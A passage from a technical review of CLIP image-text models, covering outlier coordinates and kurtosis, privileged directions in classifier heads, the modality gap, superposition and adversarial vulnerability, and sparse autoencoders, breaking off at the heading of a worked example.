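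But a model without outliers may still be fairly robust, so separating zero-shot models from fine-tuned ones isn't the same as separating robust models from non-robust ones. The ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp, another web-scale collection, keeps 15 points of effective robustness after fine-tuning, with a kurtosis of 3.1. That is twice as much robustness as the zero-shot ResNet50 trained on YFCC-15M, which has outliers. NoCLIP, which Fang and colleagues trained without a text encoder, has 4 points and a kurtosis of only 3.4.

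The size of the kurtosis is also a weak indicator of robustness. Four zero-shot models have an effective robustness of 24 points, and their kurtosis ranges from 10.9 to 74.6. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between kurtosis and effective robustness is about 0.6, but this comes almost entirely from the three trained on the small YFCC-15M and CC-12M collections. Those three are low on both measures, and among the other nine the correlation is about zero. The four highest kurtosis values all belong to OpenAI's models, which suggests that something in OpenAI's training recipe or data matters more for the size of the outliers than robustness does.

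Like the concept count, kurtosis tracks robustness better within a single model as it is fine-tuned. In the blends of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, the kurtosis of the OpenAI and LAION models fell gradually along with their robustness. In the YFCC and CC-12M models, it dropped substantially only after robustness had peaked.

Outlier coordinates can't be what makes a CLIP model robust. Applying the same random rotation to both encoders' outputs changes no cosine similarity, so the rotated model makes the same zero-shot predictions and is exactly as robust as the original. But its kurtosis should be close to 3, which means that each of the twelve models has an equally robust version without outliers. The outliers could still be a by-product of the training that made the model robust, but that is a weaker claim and harder to rely on for models trained differently.

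### Privileged directions

A rotation spreads a large coordinate over many axes, but the long component of the embedding is still there and only points elsewhere. To find out whether the classifier uses such components, Crabbé and colleagues went back to the singular vectors $v_i$ of the classifier head and gave each one an importance score:

$$\mathrm{Importance}(i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos\left(v_i, h^{(n)}\right)\right|$$

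The first factor is the direction's singular value as a share of the sum of all singular values, which measures how heavily the head weights the direction. The second is the average absolute cosine between the direction and the embeddings $h^{(n)}$ of $N$ images, which measures how closely the encoder's outputs align with it. A direction scores high only if both factors are large. Crabbé and colleagues call a direction privileged if its score is far above the average.

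Every zero-shot model has at least one privileged direction, and the supervised models have none. Most fine-tuned models keep the direction, but with a lower score. In the two ResNets trained on YFCC-15M, however, the privileged direction gets stronger with fine-tuning while effective robustness falls to 1 and 3 points. Models with almost no robustness can therefore have privileged directions too. NoCLIP also has one but has no outlier coordinates, so the two properties don't always occur together.

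In the zero-shot models, concept probing matches the most privileged direction mostly to textures, such as "meshed" in OpenAI's vision transformers and "knitted" and "chequered" in its ResNet50. After fine-tuning, the best matches are mostly scenes, such as "martial arts gym" in the ViT-B/16, "tennis court" in the ViT-B/32 and "mountain pass" in the ResNet50. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning replaces generic concepts with concrete ones.

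The pattern has exceptions. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M has "temple", "courtyard" and "cabana" on its most privileged direction. In the LAION-2B version, the best concept on that direction is "stained", with an average precision of 0.89, just under the threshold for counting a concept. The direction therefore has no counted concepts, although the model averages 16 per direction.

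A high importance score also doesn't prove that a direction helps tell classes apart. The rows of a zero-shot head are text embeddings, which may have a large component in common. Suppose all 1,000 rows have length one and share a component of 0.5 along one direction, with the remainder spread evenly over the other 511 directions. The shared direction then has a singular value of $0.5\sqrt{1000} \approx 15.8$, compared with about 1.2 for each of the others. If image embeddings have an average cosine of 0.5 with this direction, its importance is about 200 times that of any other. But it adds the same amount to every class score, so it has no effect on which class is predicted.

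Real class names won't share a component so exactly, and the privileged direction may help with classification. Deleting that direction from the head and measuring the accuracy again would test this directly.

### Pruning the classifier head

In the opposite experiment, Crabbé and colleagues deleted directions from the head in order of increasing singular value, setting one $\sigma_i$ after another to zero. They could remove the 80% with the smallest singular values without losing much accuracy or effective robustness. In the preprint they concluded that a small subset of directions, about 20%, explains the high robustness of zero-shot models.

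The published version corrects this. Crabbé and colleagues pruned fine-tuned and supervised models in the same way, and those also kept their performance after losing 80% of their directions. A head that needs few directions is therefore common among these classifiers and does not indicate robustness. But as the last 20% are removed, the ImageNet accuracy of the supervised models drops faster. For the ResNet50, the zero-shot model even becomes more accurate on ImageNet than the supervised one when very few directions are left. Its leading directions together evidently separate ImageNet classes rather well.

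An embedding can hold many concepts even if most of its directions can be pruned. Removing 80% of 512 directions leaves about 102, which is plenty for 1,000 classes. If the class directions in the remaining space were random, two of them would typically overlap by about 0.1. An image lying exactly along its own class direction would then score 1 for the right class and about 0.32 for the highest-scoring wrong class.

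More importantly, pruning changes the head and not the embedding. The ImageNet head only has to separate 1,000 classes, and some differences between images, such as whether a dog is indoors or what colour its lead is, don't help with that. A direction that carries such a difference may have a tiny singular value in this head but a large one in a head built from the names of rooms or colours. Even the 102 remaining directions can represent more than 102 concepts if the concepts are sparse.

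### Data and the optimiser

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the outliers. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that diverse training data may be responsible. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the training distribution, so the data could produce both the outliers and the robustness without either causing the other. The fine-tuned models fit this idea if ten epochs on ImageNet are enough to erase the outliers but only part of the robustness.

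Diverse data is less convincing as a general explanation given recent work on massive activations, a few values in a network's hidden layers that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found them in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer trained on Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), and a simple network trained on handwritten digits. None of these datasets is diverse. The comparison with CLIP is imperfect because massive activations in language models typically shrink in the last few layers, while Crabbé and colleagues measured the final output. Still, a network evidently doesn't need web-scale data to develop very large activations.

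A second possible cause is Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its path doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam's path does, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam's first step is equally long on both.

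Elhage, Lasenby and Olah identified Adam as the cause by elimination. Outliers persisted after they replaced layer normalisation, a rescaling step that depends slightly on the axes, with a version that doesn't. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, which counts against limited numerical precision as the cause. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with gradient descent.

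This is good evidence that Adam aligns large components with the axes in a small language model, but Adam can't explain the difference between CLIP models and supervised ones. Crabbé and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, both to fine-tune their CLIP models and to train the supervised ResNets from scratch, and all of these models had a kurtosis between 2.9 and 4.6. Adam may be the reason a large component lies on an axis, but something else has to produce the component.

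### Attention with nothing to do

In a transformer, attention lets each token (in an image encoder, a patch of the image) collect information from the others. The attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere. The weight often goes to a token that carries little information, and a very large activation in that token effectively draws the weight there. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), whom Crabbé and colleagues cite, found that outliers in language models are linked to attention on separator tokens. They reduced the outliers by changing the attention mechanism so that a head can do nothing.

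Similarly, a few patches in vision transformers develop unusually long vectors. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) recounts that Darcet and colleagues proposed adding empty tokens, called registers, to the input so that the network could use them instead of overwriting image patches. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) decomposed both kinds of token in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The long patch vectors mainly carried background and texture, while the registers carried more meaningful content. This recalls the textures on CLIP's privileged directions, but DINOv2 is a different model, and a long vector at one position is not the same as a large coordinate in the final embedding.

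At least some of these tokens harm CLIP's performance. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced them with nearby normal tokens in the final layers of a ViT-L/14. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the share of searches between images and captions that returned the right result first rose from 35.3% to 37.5% in one direction and from 56.1% to 57.7% in the other.

Idle attention heads are a less plausible cause of outlier features in CLIP's ResNets, which use attention only to pool the image at the end. OpenAI's ResNet50 still has a kurtosis of 73.6, while the supervised ResNets that Crabbé and colleagues trained with the same attention pooling have a kurtosis of 2.9.

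### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's modality gap also depends on a few coordinates. Training pulls matching images and captions together, but image and text embeddings still occupy separate regions of the space. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) examined this gap coordinate by coordinate in contrastive models including OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Most coordinates have nearly the same mean for images and texts, but a few have very different means, and two of these are enough to separate image embeddings from text embeddings perfectly.

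A coordinate that is very large in nearly all images raises the kurtosis of nearly all image embeddings. The coordinates behind the gap are therefore good candidates for the outlier features of Crabbé and colleagues, but confirming this would require comparing the two lists for the same model.

When Schrodi and colleagues set the coordinates with the largest differences to zero, one after another, the gap closed, but performance fell sharply before partly recovering. The model's predictions had come to depend on these coordinates, but this doesn't mean having them is an advantage. Across 98 models, those with a larger gap performed slightly better, but after controlling for factors such as model size, a larger gap was associated with worse performance.

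Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions. A caption describes only a little of what an image shows, and the image encoder can't determine which part, so it can't match the caption's embedding exactly. Pushing mismatched pairs apart then reduces the contrastive loss more than pulling matched pairs together, and the gap is a by-product. They tested this by varying how much information the captions contain, using synthetic images of digits and real photographs.

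*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) instead attributes the gap to the contrastive loss acting in a high-dimensional space. But the number of dimensions doesn't seem to matter much by itself. *Mind the Gap* (2022) trained CLIP models with embeddings of 64, 128, 256 and 512 dimensions and measured a gap of 0.34 to 0.35 in all four.

If the outliers come from contrastive training on captions, that would explain why they disappear when a model trains on labels. But Crabbé and colleagues found no outliers in the ImageNet-Captions models, which train with the same loss on real captions. These models saw fewer than half a million images, though, and outliers may need longer training or more varied captions to develop. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on natural images alone for their work on renditions. Measuring the kurtosis at intervals during such training would help separate the effect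 of the loss from that of diverse data.

### Adversarial robustness

Fahradyan and colleagues connect massive activations to a different kind of robustness, against adversarial perturbations. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and behaves linearly within each one. In their account, a very large activation moves an image's representation far from the boundaries between regions, so a small change to the pixels is less likely to cross one. When they set the four largest activations of a small vision transformer to zero, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 40% to 22%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it by only about one point. Zeroing the four largest also lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points, so part of the drop in robustness may come from general damage to the network.

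*Robustness Tokens* (2025), by contrast, suggests that adversarial attacks exploit massive activations in large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models. Extra tokens trained to protect the models returned these activations to normal in DINOv2, but in OpenCLIP the activations on attacked images seemed, if anything, to grow. Neither result directly addresses natural shifts such as sketches or unusual viewpoints. Large activations guarantee neither robustness to those shifts nor protection against attacks.

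### How outliers differ from superposition

Outliers depend on how unevenly an embedding's length is spread over the axes, which is a different property from how many concept directions share the space, the concern of superposition. A random rotation removes the outliers without changing the overlaps between concept directions. A model can also have outliers without superposition, for instance if every concept has its own axis and one concept is always very strong.

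High kurtosis can even come from the opposite of superposition. Suppose each concept has its own coordinate, and five of 512 coordinates are active at equal strength in any one image. The kurtosis is then about 100, higher than in any of the twelve CLIP models, although no coordinate is unusual when averaged over many images. The average kurtosis can't distinguish this arrangement from one in which the same few coordinates are huge in every image. To tell them apart, one has to check whether the large coordinates change from image to image.

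The two do affect each other through cosine similarity. In the example with a single coordinate of 18, that coordinate makes up about 40% of the embedding's squared length. If it is the same in every image, any two images have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.4 even if they share no concepts, and the concepts that distinguish them have to fit into the remaining 60% of the squared length.

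## Interference, errors and robustness

The concepts in an image share the embedding's fixed length with each other and with any outlier coordinate, so each contributes less as the number of concepts grows. Overlaps between concepts may also help attackers, who can combine many small overlaps until a model detects a concept that isn't there. Polysemantic features may also make a classifier more sensitive to noise or unfamiliar images. These effects differ in their causes and in the evidence for them, although people often discuss them all as "superposition". The work on images with several objects used CLIP models, but the work on attacks and monosemantic features used toy models and fairly small image classifiers, so applying those later results to CLIP is an extrapolation.

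### Dilution in images with several objects

Suppose that an image contains $k$ concepts at equal strength and that their directions are perpendicular, so there is no interference at all. Their sum has length $\sqrt{k}$, and its cosine with each of the concepts is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

If an image embedding is the sum of equally weighted, orthogonal concept directions, its cosine with each one is 0.71 for two concepts, 0.5 for four and 0.35 for eight. If one object is three times as prominent as each of seven others, its cosine is 0.75 and the others have 0.25 each. A component common to all images lowers these cosines further. If it makes up 40% of the embedding's squared length, eight equal concepts have a cosine of 0.27 each.

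How much this matters depends on how someone uses the model. Zero-shot classification compares labels for the same image, so dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change their order. But a fixed threshold of 0.4 would find every object in a picture of six and none in a picture of seven. Image search compares scores across images, so a search for "bicycle" would rank a bicycle on its own far above a street scene with a bicycle and seven other things in it, which may not be what the user wants.

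Interference, rather than dilution alone, makes absent objects look present. A label with a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.044 with the image, however many objects the image shows, and the highest cosine among 1,000 such labels is about 0.14. It would take about 50 equal concepts to dilute each one to 0.14. Real labels are related, so their overlaps are larger. A label that overlaps by 0.5 with two of the eight objects, and not with the other six, has a cosine of $2 \times 0.5/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$, the same as an object in the image. This error would occur without normalisation too, because normalisation shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

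### Which colour belongs to which object

Adding up concepts also loses information about how they belong together. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no embedding space scored by cosine similarity can represent both what is in an image and which attribute belongs to which object. They first argue that the ideal embedding of an image with two objects is the normalised sum of the embeddings of the single objects. An attribute then adds a small step in the direction of its own text embedding. For a red car and a black ball, this gives, up to scale,

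$$(1-\delta)(\text{car} + \text{ball}) + p\,\text{red} + q\,\text{black}$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ and $q$ are the sizes of the steps. A black car and a red ball give the same sum, so the two images have the same embedding and no caption can tell them apart.

Kang and colleagues use "superposition" to mean this adding of vectors, not the packing of more concepts into a space than it has dimensions. Their proof assumes that there are no more object concepts than dimensions, so binding could fail even in a space with enough dimensions for every object.

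The proof doesn't quite support the impossibility claim, however. The condition that Kang and colleagues place on an image of two objects is only that it must be closer to the labels of those objects than to any other label. To get the sum, they replace this condition with an optimisation problem, which maximises the similarity to the two objects and minimises the similarity to all the rest. Many other vectors satisfy the original condition. Take perpendicular unit directions for "car", "ball", "red" and "black", and a fifth direction $u$. Embed the red car and black ball along

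$$\text{car} + \text{ball} + \tfrac12\text{red} + \tfrac12\text{black} + \tfrac12 u$$

and the swapped pair along the same vector with $-\tfrac12 u$. Each image still has a cosine of 0.60 with "car" and zero with any absent object, but the cosine between the two images is now 0.82 instead of 1. The other conditions on objects and attributes can hold as well.

In this case $u$ acts as one more concept, "the car is the red one". An embedding would need many such directions. A hundred objects and twenty colours make 2,000 pairings, too many for 512 dimensions to hold at right angles. But any one image contains only a few of these pairings, and superposition can accommodate sparse concepts, so it could be part of a solution to the binding problem. However, training may not lead a model to learn such directions.

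Existing models do badly on three tests of attribute binding. The table shows the accuracies Kang and colleagues measured. NegCLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned with deliberately misleading captions, and the similarity map is Kang and colleagues' own method.

| Model | CLEVR-bind | Natural Colors | Visual Genome attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.2% | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
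| NegCLIP | 21.8% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| SigLIP | 13.3% | 53.6% | 48.4% |
| BLIP | 11.1% | 56.2% | 59.4% |
| Similarity map, trained on COCO | 39.9% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

An embedding that had only lost the binding would score at chance on CLEVR-bind. Scores of 11% and 13% are below chance, which suggests another cause, perhaps a preference for certain wrong captions. NegCLIP's 72.4% on a different test is also evidence against a purely geometric explanation, since the model still compares one image vector with one text vector by cosine. However, its training captions resemble the wrong captions in that test, and it does no better than chance on CLEVR-bind.

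The similarity map keeps CLIP's encoders frozen but replaces the usual comparison between one image vector and one caption vector. It takes the cosine between every image patch and every caption token, and a small convolutional network learns to score the resulting grid. With ViT-B/16 as the base model, this doubles the accuracy on CLEVR-bind. Some of the gain may come from the extra training, which used about 20,000 samples. Still, the frozen encoders evidently capture a good deal of information about which property is where, and the usual comparison makes little use of it.

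It remains unclear where the information about which color belongs to which object gets lost. The image embedding might contain it while the text embedding doesn't, or the two might encode it in directions that don't match. One could test this by training a linear classifier on image embeddings alone to distinguish a red cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and red sphere. If it succeeded on new images, the fault would lie in the text encoder or in the matching of images to text.

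### How small overlaps add up

In an ordinary image, the overlaps between concepts have mixed signs, so most of the interference cancels, but an attacker can choose the signs so that it adds up. Elhage and colleagues connected superposition with adversarial examples in their toy models, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) develops this idea.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the reading of concept $i$ without touching that concept. He can change the strengths of the others by amounts $\delta_j$, as long as the total size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, is no more than $\eta$. The reading then changes by

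$$\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j) \;\leq\; \eta\,\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq i}(a_i \cdot a_j)^2}$$

and he reaches the upper limit by changing each concept in proportion to its overlap with the target. For 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to about 16, so the square root is 4. With $\eta = 0.2$, the reading rises by 0.8, which is nearly as much as if the concept were present at full strength. Each of the other concepts changes by only about 0.002. A random change of the same total size would typically move the reading by less than 0.01.

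The gain depends on how many concepts share the space. With 733 directions, the same attack moves the reading by 0.24, and with perpendicular directions it has no effect. This calculation assumes more control than a real attacker has, since a real attacker controls pixels and can't set thousands of concept strengths one by one. It also leaves out any threshold that suppresses weak concepts. But it describes only a single layer, and Gorton and Lewis point out that errors from one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

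### Attacks on models with controlled superposition

Testing whether superposition causes vulnerability requires changing the amount of superposition and measuring the effect. Gorton and Lewis did this with toy models that compress 100 artificial concepts into 20 dimensions and then rebuild them. They trained 30 models, varying how often each concept appeared in the data from always to a tenth of the time. When concepts were rarer, the models again packed more of them together, and attacks with a tenth of the average input's length did more damage. There was one dip, where the concepts formed opposite pairs. Changing how rare the concepts are also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller, because a rarer concept leaves fewer ReLUs open to an attack.

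In the reverse experiment, adversarial training, which means training a network partly on attacked inputs, reduced the number of concepts that the toy models packed into each dimension. Ordinary models had about twice the average interference of adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained models were also more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the amount of superposition doesn't fully explain robustness even in these toy models.

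Nobody can directly measure superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in. They compared ResNet18s trained on ImageNet with attacks of different strengths and found that more robust networks had lower error for a given number of active latents (the autoencoder's units). They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the concepts overlapped less.

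They also found that clean images activated an average of 126 latents in the network's last stage, while images attacked with projected gradient descent, a strong method that works in many small steps, activated 351. A weaker one-step attack raised the average only to 128. The jump to 351 fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering concepts at once. But attacked images are also unlike ordinary ones, and an autoencoder may use more latents for any unfamiliar image.

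Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a more specific prediction. They treat each row of a classifier head as the direction of a class, and they force the rows to overlap by inserting a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. In their toy version, a linear encoder $W_e$ compresses evidence for each class into this layer. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$ as efficiently as possible, an attacker should change it along

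$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the rows for the two classes. The formula changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_t - w_s$, including classes that have nothing to do with either. Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all.

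The same account explains why an attack on one model often works on another. When the inputs for different classes were independent, models trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations between the inputs left only one good arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers from scratch on four small-image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. An attack that changed a prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps in the head predicted these side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes shared two dimensions, and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, had a similar effect without any narrow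 layer because it compressed the embeddings into about six dimensions.

Part of this correlation follows from algebra, because a small perturbation changes the class scores by the change in the last layer multiplied by the head. In two dimensions, almost any change that favours "car" over "truck" must produce much the same pattern of side effects. The correlation also describes the form of attacks, not how easily they succeed. Attacks still worked on the networks with ten dimensions for ten classes, even though their heads had little interference. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

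Neither team tested a CLIP model, but their results might also apply to CLIP, because a zero-shot head for ImageNet has 1,000 rows, which can't all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also prove, for their linear encoder, that two models have the same best attacks if their concept directions differ only by an orthogonal matrix. Gupta and colleagues found that one such matrix maps the embeddings of one CLIP model closely onto those of another. Attacks on one CLIP model should then often work on another, but only if the two encoders also respond similarly to small pixel changes, which matching embeddings of clean images don't guarantee.

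A zero-shot head makes it easy to test whether overlap among its text embeddings matters. One could keep the image encoder fixed, choose two classes and vary the other class names in the head. If it does matter, the side effects of an attack should follow the overlaps. However, the size of the perturbation needed to make one chosen class outscore the other should stay the same, since it depends only on the encoder and those two classes' text embeddings. Testing whether crowding inside the encoder causes vulnerability would therefore need a different experiment.

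### Superposition as lossy compression

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training often increases superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should instead reduce it everywhere.

Their measure starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer with $N$ neurons. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features $F$ and the measure of superposition $\psi$ are

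$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give $F = 4$. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, $F$ is only about 2.6. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its latents without interference. This idea comes from information theory, where entropy sets the limit for lossless compression. A value of $\psi$ above 1 means that the layer has compressed its latents beyond that limit, with some loss.

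In toy models with known concepts, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. It also gave a sensible result for small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. These tasks use most of their variables on every input, so they lack the sparsity that superposition depends on. As Bereska and colleagues gave the transformers fewer dimensions, $\psi$ rose to about 1 and stayed there, and with further reductions the networks stopped working.

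Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered $F$ by up to half. Earlier work had associated dropout with more polysemantic neurons. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition, because a network that spreads each concept over several neurons to guard against losing any one of them has room for fewer concepts.

For adversarial training, they varied both the difficulty of the task and the size of the network:

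| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two classes of simple images | Increase, up to twice the original number |
| Ten classes of simple images | Mostly decrease, by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 units | Decrease at every level of difficulty |
| One hidden layer with 512 units | Increase, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Decrease by up to half in early layers, increase up to fourfold in late ones |

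Adversarial training generally increased the number of features in networks with spare capacity and reduced it in networks short of capacity. However, moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number and stronger training then reduced it, which Bereska and colleagues can't explain.

The ResNet-18 results seem to contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who found signs of less superposition in adversarially trained networks of the same design. Their networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a much harder task than CIFAR-10's ten, so capacity might explain the difference. But the two teams also used different measures. Reconstruction error depends on how well an autoencoder fits, and $F$ depends on how evenly the activation is spread over its latents. An autoencoder that splits one concept into several latents raises $F$ even if the network has learned nothing new, so Bereska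 and colleagues recommend using $F$ only for comparisons.

Their findings show that fewer features don't always mean more robustness. They don't show that interference is harmless, because $F$ doesn't measure the angles between directions. A network could add features and still become more robust if it rearranged the overlaps that an attacker would use. In Gorton and Lewis's toy models, equal amounts of superposition went with different levels of robustness, which is consistent with this.

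A CLIP model has to match hundreds of millions of varied images and captions, so one would guess that it is short of capacity and that adversarial training would reduce its superposition. This is only a guess because the largest network in the comparison was a double-width ResNet-18, and all the tasks had at most ten classes.

### Whether monosemantic features help

A classifier might do better with features that each respond to one thing, even when no one is attacking it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested this on ResNet-18s they had pretrained on images alone with SimCLR. They compared three sets of features: the network's ordinary outputs, the codes of a sparse autoencoder trained on those outputs, and the outputs of a network trained with a final ReLU, which makes them non-negative and mostly zero. They trained a linear classifier on each set to distinguish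 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Strong Gaussian noise in test images | 28.9 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Sketches | 23.5 | 24.4 | 25.2 |
| Stylised images | 16.5 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Corrupted images | 31.7 | 32.5 | 33.6 |

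The advantage of monosemantic features is large for wrong labels but small for shifted images, where it ranges from 0.7 to 2.2 points. Non-negative training does not change accuracy on clean images, so the gain on sketches would count as roughly 2 points of effective robustness. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has 31 points of effective robustness on its five shifted sets. The test sets differ, but monosemantic features of this kind are clearly not a substitute for CLIP's training data.

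In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network with and without the non-negative constraint. The constraint raised accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9% when they used a tenth of the training images, and from 75.6% to 76.1% when they used all of them. In both cases it lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests that it works by reducing overfitting.

It is less clear that monosemanticity is responsible. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the most common class. Ordinary features score 1.0%, as they would if every image activated them, since each of the 100 classes makes up 1% of the images. The score therefore largely reflects sparsity. It is also based on classes rather than concepts, so a feature that responded perfectly to "striped" would score badly because it would respond to zebras, tigers and shirts.

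A better control would be to apply a random rotation to the non-negative features, which would make each coordinate polysemantic without removing any information. A linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent from zero weights would make the same predictions before and after the rotation, provided any penalty on the weights didn't depend on the axes. If accuracy under label noise stayed the same after the rotation, that accuracy would have to come from how the images lie relative to one another in feature space, and having one meaning per coordinate would be a side effect.

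The theoretical argument in the paper has a related weakness. It compares a monosemantic feature $x_1$ with a polysemantic one, $x_1 - x_2$, in the task of deciding which of the two concepts is stronger. Zhang and colleagues rate a feature by

$$J = \frac{\lvert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rvert}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are its averages in the two classes and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ its standard deviations. On clean data the polysemantic feature is ahead, with 10.2 to 6.2, and once a quarter of the labels are wrong it falls behind. But doubling a feature halves its $J$, although it makes the classes no harder to separate. Dividing by $\sqrt{\sigma_0\sigma_1}$ removes this dependence on scale. The polysemantic feature then still loses more of its lead as the noise increases, from 74% to about 30%, but it stays ahead at every noise level. The stronger support comes from an experiment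 with 40 concepts in 20 dimensions. There, features in superposition gave 58% accuracy against 50% on clean data, but 26% against 31% when 90% of the labels were wrong.

The 2023 preprint by Crabbé and colleagues seemed to imply the opposite, that the most robust CLIP models were also the most polysemantic, which would force users to trade interpretability for robustness. The two findings don't conflict directly, because Crabbé and colleagues compared models with different training data, while Zhang and colleagues changed the features and kept the data and architecture the same. The evidence for a trade-off is also weaker now that the published version of the preprint no longer treats the concept count as a sign of robustness.

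For CLIP, one could train two linear classifiers with ImageNet labels, the first on the ordinary embeddings and the second on sparse codes of the same embeddings, and compare their accuracy on the distribution-shifted test sets. Comparing the sparse classifier with the zero-shot model would be misleading, because training on ImageNet labels can make a CLIP model much less robust whatever features the classifier uses.

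## Methods for separating mixed concepts

Sparse codes usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that describes each embedding with a few active units out of many. Researchers train it on the outputs of a finished CLIP model and leave the model unchanged. An SAE usually has more units than the embedding has dimensions, which makes sense if the embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If the concepts are mixed only because their directions don't line up with the axes, a better set of axes in the original space should be enough to separate them. Researchers can also train a CLIP model from the start to produce sparse outputs.

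### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an embedding $y$ with $d$ coordinates into the activations of $w$ units, called latents:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(y - b) + c\right)$$

The vector $b$ shifts the embeddings towards zero, and $c$ gives each latent its own threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the embedding from the latents:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat{z} + b$$

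Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and together the columns form the dictionary. If the columns match the model's concept directions $a_i$, then $\hat{z}$ estimates the concept strengths $z$. The ratio $w/d$ is the expansion factor, so with a factor of 8, a 512-dimensional embedding maps to 4,096 latents.

Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

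$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \hat{z}_i$$

averaged over many embeddings. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activation and so pushes most latents to zero. It only works if the decoder's columns have a limited length. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all its activations and double its columns, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction as it was.

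The L1 penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate a concept's strength, even when nothing interferes with the concept. Suppose an embedding lies exactly along one latent's direction at strength 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The activation $s$ that minimises $(1-s)^2 + 0.2s$ is then 0.9.

A top-k rule avoids this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the others to zero. But it gives a photograph of a plain wall as many active latents as one of a busy street. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of images, so $k$ is only the average number of active latents per image.

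### The three-concept example

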